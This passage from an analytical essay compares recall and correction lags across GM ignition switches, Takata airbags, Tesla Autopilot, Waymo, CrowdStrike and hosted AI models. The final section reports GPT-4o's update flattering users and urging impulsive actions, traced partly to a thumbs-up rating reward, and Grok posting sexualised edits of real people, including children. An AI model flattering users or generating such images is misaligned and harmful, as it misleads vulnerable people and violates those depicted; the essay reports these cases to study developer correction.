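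Part of the explanation is the way NHTSA collected data. Car makers must report deaths and injuries to it using codes for the parts involved, and there was no code for an ignition switch. GM coded the part in the Wisconsin crash as "Unknown". In 2004, a mother and her four-year-old daughter died when floodwater swept them off the road after their Ion stalled, and GM filed that case under the engine and cooling system. Someone searching these reports for a pattern would have found the cases scattered across several categories. The Center for Auto Safety argued that the codes were too limited to identify the defect.

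NHTSA had also accepted in 2005 that stalling was not always a safety defect, after GM's staff lobbied for that view. GM held the strongest evidence, including the tests, the redesign and the crash records from its lawsuits. None of this excuses NHTSA's failure to follow up the Wisconsin reports, which it could have done without further data from GM. In July 2013, before he knew about the switch, the head of NHTSA's defects office complained to GM that it was "slow to communicate" and "slow to act". The agency had concluded that GM tended to focus on proving that problems were not safety defects.

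### The duty to report a defect

American law already required manufacturers such as GM to notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect was related to safety. This deadline is weak because it runs from the manufacturer's own determination, so a company that has not reached a conclusion can claim that the five days have not begun.

At GM only the committee of three vice-presidents could make that determination, and the matter had to pass through several other groups first. The committee voted on 31 January 2014, and GM notified NHTSA five working days later, on 7 February. GM met the deadline if it is counted from the vote, but prosecutors counted from the spring of 2012, when some GM staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags, and concluded that GM had missed it by about 20 months.

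The prosecutors' reading better serves the purpose of the law, because a company can postpone a vote for as long as it likes. But it is harder to enforce, because prosecutors had to establish who knew what inside a very large company. They did so after the recall, using GM's internal records. NHTSA saw none of those records in 2012, so it could not have known that any deadline had passed.

Congress has set no criminal penalty for late reporting, so prosecutors had to charge GM under other laws, for concealing facts from a regulator and for defrauding buyers of certified used cars. GM had already settled NHTSA's separate inquiry into the timing of the recall through a *Consent Order* (2014).

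A deadline that ran from the start of a company's formal investigation would leave less room for delay. Under that rule, GM would have had to tell NHTSA about the stalling in the summer of 2005 and about the airbag failures in August 2011, two and a half years before the recall. But NHTSA would also receive many more reports about faults that turn out to be harmless, and it had already failed to act on a far more specific warning in 2007.

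## Takata airbags and the repair of cars already sold

GM spent most of its delay deciding whether to recall the ignition switch, but with airbags from the Japanese supplier Takata, the longest delay came after the decision. The defective parts were already in tens of millions of cars, and carmakers had to find each car, persuade its owner to bring it in and have a replacement ready. Eleven years after NHTSA ordered them to replace the airbags, millions of cars still have the original parts.

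Much of the evidence comes from four reports issued between 2017 and 2020 by John Buretta, a former US prosecutor whom NHTSA chose in December 2015 to monitor the recalls. The reports are detailed, but Buretta helped design many of the measures he assessed, so his claims about what worked need some caution.

### How the inflators fail

An airbag inflator is a metal canister that holds an explosive propellant. When sensors detect a crash, an electric spark ignites the propellant, which burns quickly but evenly and pushes gas through vents into the airbag. Buretta (2017), in *The State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*, traces the fault to Takata's choice of propellant. Takata was the only major manufacturer to use a form of ammonium nitrate that degrades over years of humidity and repeated temperature swings. The degraded propellant burns too fast, so the canister bursts and drives pieces of metal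 through the airbag into the person behind it.

The inflators can kill even in a minor crash. The first victim on Buretta's list, an 18-year-old in Oklahoma, bumped another car in a parking lot in May 2009. One man died without a crash, when he struck the inflator with a hammer while repairing his car.

New inflators of this type usually work properly, so tests on new parts would miss most of the danger. The risk also varies greatly between inflators. It is highest in the group the industry calls "Alpha", whose propellant Takata exposed to high humidity in its own factory. Tests suggested that half or more of these inflators would explode if a crash set them off. Among the rest, the danger is greatest in old cars from hot, humid places such as Florida and the Texas coast.

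### From the first recall to a national one

Carmakers began recalling Takata inflators in 2008, about eight years after the first affected cars went on sale, so the first sign of the defect came no later than that year. The recalls then grew piecemeal. By October 2015 they covered 23.4 million airbags in more than 19 million cars, and NHTSA had linked the fault to seven American deaths (*Takata Recall Update*). A government inspector general later found that NHTSA had taken only "minimal action" over low repair rates between 2008 and 2015 (Claims Journal, *Gov't Report Accuses NHTSA of Inadequate Recall Monitoring*, 2018).

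Much like GM, Takata had kept quiet about safety defects. In a consent order of 3 November 2015, NHTSA concluded that the company had broken the law by failing to report them and by disobeying the agency's orders. Takata agreed to pay a penalty and phase out the propellant. NHTSA has since described the company's conduct as "years of deception".

On the same day, NHTSA ordered the 12 carmakers then involved to plan for the repair of every affected car by the end of 2017. That deadline became obsolete in May 2016, when NHTSA and Takata concluded, after further tests and a report by an outside expert, that every inflator with this propellant and no drying agent had to be recalled. The number of inflators due for recall rose from about 23 million to about 70 million, and seven more carmakers joined the programme. The decision lag, counted from 2008 to that conclusion, was about eight years.

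The delay was longer for some cars. GM asked NHTSA to exempt its vehicles, arguing that the fault was inconsequential in them. The agency refused in November 2020, which added about 6 million vehicles to the recall four and a half years after the national decision.

Carmakers could not replace 70 million inflators at once because there were not enough parts. NHTSA therefore sorted the cars into 12 groups by age, climate and the position of the airbag, and had carmakers start repairs group by group between March 2016 and September 2020. For each of the later groups, carmakers had to plan to repair 15% of the cars within one quarter and all of them within ten quarters. The schedule left some people driving for years with an inflator that NHTSA already considered defective. But if parts are scarce, sending them first to the cars most likely to kill someone prevents more deaths than sending them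 to whoever asks first.

### How many inflators carmakers replaced

The table combines the counts in *Takata Recall Update*, Claims Journal (2017), Buretta's *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (2018) and his updates of January and December 2020 with the recall totals that NHTSA published alongside them. The later counts include inflators that carmakers had "accounted for" without replacing them.

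| Date | Inflators under recall | Replaced or accounted for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 23.4 million | 5.3 million | 22.5% |
| September 2017 | 43 million | 18 million | 42% |
| October 2018 | 50 million | 33 million | 67% |
| January 2020 | 56 million | 40 million | 72% |
| December 2020 | 67 million | 50 million | 75% |

The share rose slowly partly because the recall kept growing. Over those five years the number of inflators dealt with rose more than ninefold.

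The last rows also show more progress than repairs alone would. Carmakers could stop looking for a car if it was at least five years old, nobody had registered it for three years and another data source confirmed that it was off the road. They had replaced about 41 million inflators by the end of 2020, nearly 5 million of them that year. The other 9 million of the 50 million were mostly in cars that had been scrapped, stolen or exported. Leaving those cars out of the count of remaining dangers is reasonable, since most of them no longer threaten anyone, but it means that some of the progress came from cars ageing out of use rather than from repairs.

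Owners have continued to retire old cars, which has helped reduce the number that still need Takata airbags replaced. DealershipGuy's *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced* reports, using figures from the vehicle-history company CARFAX, that the number fell from 6 million to nearly 5 million in two years. The remaining vehicles are roughly one in ten of those recalled. Honda had replaced or accounted for more than 95% of its inflators by September 2024, according to Carrier Management (2024).

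The recall took more than ten years to reach a 95% completion rate, and people died in the meantime. NHTSA now counts 28 deaths and at least 400 injuries in the United States. Buretta's first report lists eight deaths before the November 2015 order and five after it. If the 15 deaths that NHTSA confirmed later also happened after the order, as seems likely, 20 of the 28 victims died while repairs were still under way.

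The death rate has also fallen less than the repair figures would suggest. Nine people died from 2014 to 2016, an average of three a year, and the 15 deaths confirmed since November 2017 average about 1.7 a year. Over the same period the number of dangerous inflators still in cars fell from about 49 million (the eventual 67 million less the 18 million already dealt with) to 17 million by the end of 2020, and it has fallen much further since. There are few enough deaths that chance could explain some of this, but the pattern fits a propellant that becomes more dangerous with age. In the harm formula, the number of dangerous inflators (N) fell while the risk from each one (r) rose, and the last cars that carmakers reach are among the most dangerous. Without the repairs the death rate would almost certainly have risen.

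### Why so many cars went unrepaired

In the early years the main obstacle was a shortage of parts. Takata had made its inflators in two basic shapes and customised them for particular models, so a part for one car seldom fitted another. Suppliers had to build and test new production lines, including some for cars that had not been made for years. By November 2015 the best-performing carmaker, which had been making repairs for more than 18 months and had no serious shortage, had repaired 41% of its recalled cars. The next best had repaired 22%, and several had repaired less than 10%.

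Some carmakers told owners by letter that their airbag was dangerous but that no replacement was available, which left the owners confused and frustrated. GM's recall manager had feared this when she argued for waiting until parts were ready. Other carmakers fitted a new inflator with the same propellant as an interim repair. The new inflator was safe for several years because the propellant takes time to degrade, but the car then had to come back for a second repair. By late 2017, carmakers expected to recall about 4.1 million such cars again.

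Supply had largely recovered by then, but 25 million inflators still had to be replaced. The difficulty was now finding owners and persuading them. More than 75% of the cars were over ten years old, and owners of old cars have often bought them second-hand and seldom visit the brand's dealers. Carmakers took owners' addresses from state vehicle registers, which worked until about 60% of the cars had been repaired. After that, around half of the registration records for unrepaired cars were wrong. Buretta's team went door to door in Houston and South Florida and found that 80% of the wrong records were for cars the listed owner had sold, and the rest were for owners who had moved. In some cases, a written-off car could pass through as many as four owners before a state learned of any sale.

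Many owners who received a letter ignored it. Early letters were often only in English and described the defect in technical language. Participants in focus groups in Texas in 2016 assumed that the recall covered few models and was not serious. Some owners suspected that the free repair was a trick. When one carmaker sent people to ask owners why they had not acted, 29% had not understood the urgency, 29% said the car no longer ran, 28% did not deal with dealers and 14% could not do without the car.

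A few inflators went back into use. In March 2017 an 18-year-old in Las Vegas suffered severe neck injuries in a minor crash in a 2002 Honda Accord. An insurer had written the car off in 2015. Someone then rebuilt it with an inflator from a salvage yard and sold it to her family, who had no reasonable way of knowing about the inflator.

### What raised the repair rate

Letters to owners worked better when carmakers had better addresses. Insurers know where their customers live because they bill them. When one carmaker wrote to owners at addresses from insurers' records, between 13% and 20% of recipients had the repair done, compared with less than 2% for letters sent to registration addresses. Some of that gap arises because a currently insured car is almost certainly on the road and has an owner who pays bills. But the insurers' records matched less than 2% of that carmaker's unrepaired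 cars.

The sender's name on a recall letter also affected how many owners responded. By November 2020, 18 states had allowed carmakers to send letters under the logo of the state's motor vehicle department, and these had gone to more than 6.5 million owners. After the mailings, repairs rose to roughly three times the number Buretta's team expected without them, but the effect usually lasted only about four weeks. If 1% of the remaining owners would have had the repair done in an ordinary month, tripling the rate for one month adds only two percentage points.

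Owners were much more likely to get the recall repair done when someone told them about the recall while working on their car. When owners heard about it at an emissions test that their state required for registration, nearly 54% of the cars were later repaired. At independent workshops, the figure was 46% if the carmaker paid the workshop for each completed repair and 25% if it paid nothing.

The most effective methods were also the hardest to use on a large scale. In a trial in Houston in late 2016, 85% of the owners whom canvassers spoke to at home made an appointment. When mobile repair, in which a mechanic comes to the car, was available, it accounted for 75% of the repairs that followed such visits. But by January 2020 it had accounted for less than 0.4% of all Takata repairs, and carmakers could offer it to at most a fifth of the remaining owners. A mechanic has to replace an inflator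 by hand, so carmakers could not fix the cars remotely with a software update.

The strongest warning a carmaker can give is not to drive the car. In February 2018 Ford told owners of certain 2006 Ranger pickups to stop driving them. The share repaired rose from 6% in January to 82% in October, according to NHTSA. Nissan issued a similar warning for nearly 84,000 vehicles in May 2024, as did Stellantis, the parent of Chrysler, for 225,000 in February 2026. The Independent's *Urgent 'do not drive' warning issued to owners of 225,000 older vehicles* reports that Stellantis had by then repaired more than 6.6 million vehicles, about 95% of those recalled.

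These warnings do not reach everyone either. A driver later died in a 2006 Ranger that was already under the order. The owner had either ignored the warning or never heard of it, according to *Feds Warn Consumers to Check for Recalls*.

Carmakers could have issued the warning not to drive more widely, but it is hard on people who need their car for work, and it would have been difficult to justify before replacement parts were available. Ford also made rapid progress with the Ranger partly because the recall was small. It is far easier to supply parts for one model year and track those cars than to do the same for several million.

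Buretta concluded in December 2020 that combining the best methods could deal with every inflator. Some carmakers have nearly done so, but the last few per cent have taken years.

The recall grew again in November 2026, when Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.12 million more vehicles in the United States (Potter, *Honda And Toyota Recall 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk*). These inflators contain a drying agent, which Takata had added to prevent the defect. Honda's monitoring found signs of degradation in some of them in certain regions, but neither company knows of any rupture in the vehicles it has recalled (Inquisitr, *Honda and Toyota recall more than 1.1 million U.S. vehicles*, 2026). Engineers found the degradation before any known injury because they were testing old inflators instead of waiting for crashes. But Honda still had no date for replacement parts.

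### Completion rates for cars and household goods

Carmakers normally repair 75% of the vehicles in an ordinary recall within 18 months, according to Krisher of the Associated Press. WardsAuto's *Recall Completion Rates Steadily Improving* describes an analysis by the consultancy SRR that found lower rates for older cars and for recalls of more than 100,000 vehicles. Buretta reports that recalls of old cars typically level off at about 60% and that most never reach that level. The Takata programme did well by that standard, but it also had a full-time monitor, binding schedules and years of publicity.

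Carmakers must report completion rates for only 18 months after a recall begins, so those figures give little information about cars still unrepaired after five or ten years.

Advertising by the regulator also helps. *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (American Marketing Association, 2021) estimates that NHTSA's online campaign "Safe Cars Save Lives" led to an average of 20,712 additional repairs per recall in its first four quarters for recalls that did not involve airbags, and more for those that did. That number of repairs would cover about 21% of the cars in a recall of 100,000, but only 0.2% in a recall of 10 million.

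Recalls correct a smaller share of household goods than of cars because the makers of household goods usually have no list of owners. Cots and sleepers also pass between families without any paperwork. The CPSC puts the overall correction rate for household goods at 65%, and Kids In Danger puts the rate for children's products already in homes at 22%.

Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies, in 2009 and recalled it in 2019, after more than 30 infants had died. According to a television report reproduced in Ubirata Online's *'Do Not Drive' warning issued for some vehicles with recalled Takata airbags* (2026), a House committee found that the company and the CPSC had known of deaths and injuries as early as 2012. That makes the detection lag about three years and the decision lag about seven. The CPSC has since received reports of about 70 more deaths, eight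 of which occurred after the recall announcement. Most of the other babies had apparently died before the announcement, but their deaths were reported only afterward, as happened with heart attacks on rofecoxib. The CPSC announced the recall again in 2023.

### Whether recalls reduce accidents

A completion rate measures how many units a recall reached, not how many injuries it prevented. In *Do Vehicle Recalls Reduce the Number of Accidents?*, the economists Benitez-Silva and Bae pointed out that nobody had measured the injuries prevented, although carmakers recalled more than 10.6 million vehicles in the United States in 2006 alone. They argued that this lack of evidence made the government and insurers reluctant to use recall data to raise repair rates. A related study, *The effects of automobile recalls on the severity of accidents*, examines whether recalls make accidents less severe.

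A defective Takata inflator does not cause crashes, so replacing it makes some crashes less deadly without reducing their number. Counting only crashes would therefore miss the recall's benefit. The defective GM ignition switch, by contrast, could both cause a crash and disable the airbags.

Even a successful recall is hard to detect in accident statistics, for the same reason that the GM switch defect would have been. The effect of recalling Takata's inflators would be even harder to detect, because the inflators caused only one to three deaths a year among tens of millions of cars.

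Researchers can get round this by pooling many recalls, but the groups they compare may then differ in ways other than the repair. Carmakers recall models because something is wrong with them, so recalled models may have more accidents than others even after a useful repair. Owners who respond to a recall letter may also be more careful drivers than those who ignore it, which would make the repair look more effective than it was. Comparing the same model before and after its recall avoids some of these problems, but the cars are older afterwards and their owners may drive them less.

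The American Marketing Association researchers say that earlier work has shown that higher repair rates reduce accidents, which supports raising those rates in general. But an average over many recalls is a poor guide to any one of them, because unless a study weights recalls by risk, it counts a defect that kills at low speed the same as a minor fault.

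## Remote software fixes at Tesla and CrowdStrike

Makers can replace the software in many newer cars and most office computers over the internet, without tracing owners, booking appointments or waiting for parts. This was impossible with Takata's inflators. In December 2023 the electric-car maker Tesla recalled about 2 million cars over its driver-assistance software, Autopilot, and updated nine in ten of them within five months. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American computer security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair most of those computers by hand.

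### What NHTSA found wrong with Autopilot

Autopilot combines a cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The car industry classes it as a Level 2 system, which means the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. The software checked whether drivers were attentive and warned those who seemed not to be.

NHTSA concluded that these checks were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. In the summary that closed its investigation, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside 489 of them, because the data were too thin, another driver was at fault, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant. The other 467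 fell into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.
- In 145, the car left a wet or otherwise slippery road.
- In 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident, usually by nudging the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car moving.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 frontal crashes for which the agency could determine how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for ten seconds or more in 19. In 82% of the incidents where investigators could trace the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Tesla's software had treated these drivers as attentive because they had satisfied its checks.

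The analysis shows that the checks failed, but not that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, because people also crash without it. Testing that would require comparing crash rates per mile with and without the system, and NHTSA found gaps in Tesla's data. Tesla's cars mostly report a crash automatically only if it sets off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that American police record. A car can also fail to report a crash if it has no phone signal or the crash breaks its antenna. Tesla could therefore send software to nearly every car it had sold without hearing about every serious crash those cars were in.

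### Eight years from release to recall

Tesla introduced Autopilot in October 2015, according to AP (2023). The first widely known American death came in May 2016, when a Tesla in Florida drove into the side of a lorry crossing its path and neither the software nor the driver braked. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. On 13 August 2021, after 11 crashes involving parked emergency vehicles, it opened the investigation that led to the recall.

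| Date of the signal | Detection lag | Decision lag |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016: fatal crash in Florida | 7 months | 7 years 7 months |
| August 2021: NHTSA opens the later investigation | 5 years 10 months | 2 years 4 months |

The better date for the signal is 2016, because the crash that year was strong enough evidence for NHTSA to investigate. In Tesla's favour, the agency did not identify a defect, and Tesla changed the software repeatedly over the following years. But similar crashes continued. In July 2023 a Tesla in Virginia hit the side of a lorry turning across its path, and NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash.

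The later investigation alone took more than two years. It covered 830,000 cars and 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs when NHTSA upgraded it in June 2022 (Fortune, 2022). By the time of the recall, it covered 2,031,220 cars, partly because Tesla had kept selling them. Four of the 14 deaths in NHTSA's analysis occurred between August 2022 and August 2023, while the agency was collecting data and meeting with Tesla.

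Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the notice that American law requires, gives the company's account of how the case ended. NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions in October 2023. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but decided on 5 December to recall the cars anyway, to resolve the investigation. Two days later it was building cars with the new software. On 12 December, a week after a decision that had taken years, it began sending the update to cars already sold.

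### How quickly the update reached the cars

Cars with a cabin camera and newer computers got the update first, and older ones followed. In its first progress report, from May 2024, Tesla counted 1,821,966 updated cars, or 90% of those recalled. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), which collects these reports, shows 98% by October 2024 and 99% by January 2026. An ordinary car recall takes about 18 months to reach 75%.

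About 24,000 cars still lacked the update in January 2026. Some of them are probably off the road, since the recall includes cars built as early as 2012, but Tesla had recorded none as scrapped or exported. Other recalls by software update have gone just as well. By July 2026, Tesla had updated more than 99% of the 1.85 million cars recalled over unlatched bonnets, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026).

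### Whether the Autopilot update worked

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the update had fixed the problem. It knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software (NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024)). The crashes were of the same three kinds as before, but the agency recorded no injuries.

Those 20 crashes don't prove that the update failed. They occurred over a little more than four months, a lower rate than the roughly 17 relevant crashes a month that NHTSA had counted in the year to August 2023. But the two rates are not comparable, because the 20 came from a preliminary count and few cars had the update at the start of the period.

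The contents of the update are better evidence. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, the agency went through its five parts:

1. Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two. With this setting, turning the wheel switches off both steering and cruise control, so the car slows noticeably and the driver is less likely to think that it is still steering.
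2. The software became stricter about attention near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways.
3. It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on.
4. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week.
5. In two models, the warnings became larger and moved higher up the screen.

The single-pull setting addressed the 111 crashes in which drivers had switched off Autosteer by accident, but it was off by default in cars that Tesla updated remotely. Owners had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving. NHTSA's completion figures count every car with the new software, including those whose owners never turned the setting on. The agency's engineers also tested cars with and without the update while the cabin camera was covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began.

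A remote repair is also easier to undo than a mechanical one. A new inflator stays in the car, but Tesla could alter its remedy with any later update, and it had already changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring in the third part. NHTSA asked why, and also why Tesla had sent out separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes without including them in the recall. When a company can fix a fault without a recall, the regulator and the public may never learn about the fault.

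Even stricter warnings might not have been enough. Research by Cummings, who studies how people use automated systems, suggests that drivers have little left to think about once a car takes over the steering, and that many let their minds wander even with their eyes on the road (Fortune, 2024). If so, the remedy would have to restrict where Autopilot works, which Tesla's update largely did not do. Tesla says Autosteer, when used without its separate city-driving feature, is meant for controlled-access highways, but drivers could still turn it on elsewhere.

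NHTSA appears not to have announced a result, more than two years after it opened the inquiry. Remote fixes were enough in another case. In April 2026 the agency closed an investigation into a feature that lets owners move their parked Teslas by phone, after updates improved how the cars detected obstacles such as gates (CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*). The incidents were low-speed collisions with no reported injuries, and Tesla could directly change the software that failed to detect the obstacles, whereas the Autopilot fix had to change how people behaved.

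### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs taxis with no driver, so human inattention can't explain why some of them passed stopped school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Bus cameras in the Austin, Texas, school district recorded 19 such cases, and in one a student was still in the road (NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025)).

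The fault came from a rule that Waymo's cars should not hold up buses and other priority vehicles. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* explains from the recall documents that a car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on if its software calculated that it might be in the bus's way. The faulty software was released on 20 August 2025. Waymo replaced it across the whole fleet by 17 November, about three months later, and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. By the usual measures this was an excellent recall, with a short detection lag and every vehicle fixed before the recall was announced.

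But the cars kept passing school buses after the update. Austin officials counted at least five more cases, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, and The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* described one on 19 December. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. It said most of the incidents had happened after the fleet received the new software (Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

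Waymo told Reuters that it had since made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This implies that the first update left the problem unsolved for up to four months. Part of the clean record also covers the summer break, when few school buses were running.

Waymo controls every car in its fleet, so it could have paused them faster than it could rewrite their software. The Austin school district had asked it to stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school. Wilkins reports in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined. Its position had some merit. Nobody had been hurt, the sensors that detect pedestrians still worked, and NPR notes that independent analyses support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers, so fewer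 Waymos might have meant more human-driven cars near schools. But the request covered only one city for about eight hours a day, and the software fix Waymo was relying on had not worked.

Outsiders found the original fault and its recurrence because they had cameras on the buses. Waymo's cars also record their surroundings, but the software that misjudged the buses was unlikely to flag its own decisions as mistakes.

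### Why CrowdStrike's update crashed Windows

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that companies, hospitals and governments install to detect attacks on their computers. Falcon runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch everything else. Windows closes an ordinary program that tries to read memory it has no right to, but if code in the kernel does so, Windows stops the whole computer to prevent worse damage and shows a blue error screen.

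CrowdStrike sends Falcon frequent small files that describe new kinds of attack. Its root cause analysis, published in August 2024, explains what went wrong with one of them. A type of rule introduced that February had 21 fields, but the program that applied the rules supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required it. The program read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking tool had passed the file because the tool was also designed on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

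CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 Universal Time and reversed the change 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed by then. These were less than 1% of those in use, but they included computers at airlines, banks, broadcasters and hospitals. Machines that were switched off or offline in between were not affected.

Even a reversal after ten minutes would have left more than a million computers broken, assuming they crashed at a steady rate of about 109,000 a minute. Most probably received the file early on, which would make the number higher.

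### Repairing the computers by hand

The reversal stopped new crashes but did little for computers that had already crashed. Falcon loads early in Windows startup, so an affected computer usually loaded the bad file and crashed again before it could download the corrected one. Some computers got the corrected file after repeated restarts. For the rest, someone had to start each machine in a recovery mode and delete the bad file. Many companies encrypt their disks, so their staff first had to find a separate recovery key for each computer.

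CrowdStrike therefore could not repair the fault through the remote channel that had spread it in minutes. Its chief executive said that 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 25 July, and the company reported about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the update. Those percentages include computers that had never crashed, so they make the repair look somewhat faster than it was. It was still far quicker than a car recall, because the owners knew at once that their machines were broken and had a strong reason to fix them.

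Most of the cost came after the reversal, while computers were waiting for repair. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly, of which insurance would cover 10 to 20%. The estimate omits smaller businesses and the rest of the world, and Parametrix sells insurance against such outages. Delta Air Lines put its loss at about $500 million after cancelling some 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike replied that Delta's own systems were largely to blame for the slow recovery, and other American airlines did resume normal service sooner.

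### What staged rollout would have changed

In a staged rollout, a company sends an update to a small share of machines, checks that they still work, and then sends it to the rest in steps. CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself with some of this caution, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent the small rule files to everyone at once, because a rule describing a new attack protects nobody until it arrives.

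CrowdStrike's review concluded that the rule files should also go out in stages, starting with a small test group, and that each stage should wait for evidence from the one before. It promised further testing and more customer control over when the files arrive. The review did not estimate how many crashes staging would have prevented, but if the first stage had covered 1% of the computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. An hour's pause would have been more than enough to reveal the fault, because the machines failed almost immediately. It would also have delayed protection for the other 99%, which matters during a fast-moving attack, but a company can shorten the pause in an emergency without removing it.

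Staged release works much less well when the harm is slow or rare. If Tesla had given Autopilot to only 1% of its drivers, it would have seen about two of the 211 frontal crashes that NHTSA identified over more than five and a half years. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week in 2025, and Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 school bus violations in roughly the three months before the fix. At that rate, a trial on 1% of the fleet would have taken about a year to produce one recorded violation. To catch that fault earlier, Waymo would have had to test its cars against stopped school buses before release.

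## GPT-4o, Grok and Claude Fable 5 on their developers' servers

Tesla had to send new software to 2 million cars, and CrowdStrike's customers had to repair most of their crashed computers by hand. Changing a hosted AI model is simpler because the model runs on servers that its developer controls or rents, and people use it over the internet. When the developer changes the model on those servers, it changes for every user.

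### What a developer can do after release

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts the ways to correct an AI model after release into five groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block certain people, or admit only approved ones |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour, or the number of applications that use the model |
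| Limits on capabilities | Filter out dangerous answers, shorten the text the model can handle at once, or retrain it to refuse certain tasks |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes uses, or stop the model from browsing the web |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut power to its servers, or delete it |

Developers can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company finds that people are using its model for a political destabilisation campaign. While it identifies the culprits, it caps the number of prompts for everyone except approved customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services.

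The milder measures matter because shutdown becomes more expensive as customers come to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers could build products on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model once it is part of many other firms' products, since customers whose applications break may move to a competitor. They recommend that developers put the right to make corrections into their contracts and arrange substitutes in advance.

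They exclude open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and call the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for those models. A developer can't switch off a copy that runs on someone else's computer or filter its answers.

### GPT-4o and the flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI said in a 2 May review that the model had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

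By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the update was a mistake. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The three lags totaled about four days.

OpenAI had some warning before the release. Its automated tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users people seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for excessive agreement in its release process. It relied on the test and trial results and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision. It would be harsh to count the testers' doubts as the signal, and so the entire delay as a decision lag, because a feeling that something is off is much vaguer evidence than the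 failed tests GM had for its ignition switch. But the doubts were reason enough to spend a few more days investigating.

A staged rollout would have stopped CrowdStrike's faulty file, because a crashed computer is obviously broken. OpenAI's trial with a small group instead made the flattering model look good, since many people enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had the same weakness. The company concluded that this and other changes had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check.

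Nobody has measured the harm from the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had said a month earlier that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update had led one in 10,000 of them to make a bad decision, it would have affected 50,000 people in four days.

The rollback also restored a model that may have had a milder form of the same fault. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide two weeks before the update have sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o encouraged their son instead of directing him to help. OpenAI denies responsibility. When it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users objected that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. Patients did not campaign in this way for the return of rofecoxib. The ability to reverse any change in a day also lets a developer undo a correction.

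### Grok and the sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. In late December 2025 X made it easy to edit any posted picture with Grok. Thousands of users told it to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children.

The press had reported complaints by 2 January. On 9 January X limited image requests to Grok's public account to paying subscribers, but anyone could still make such images in the separate Grok app. On 14 January X said it had blocked the account, including for subscribers, from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Counting from 2 January, the decision lag was seven days for the first restriction and twelve for the second.

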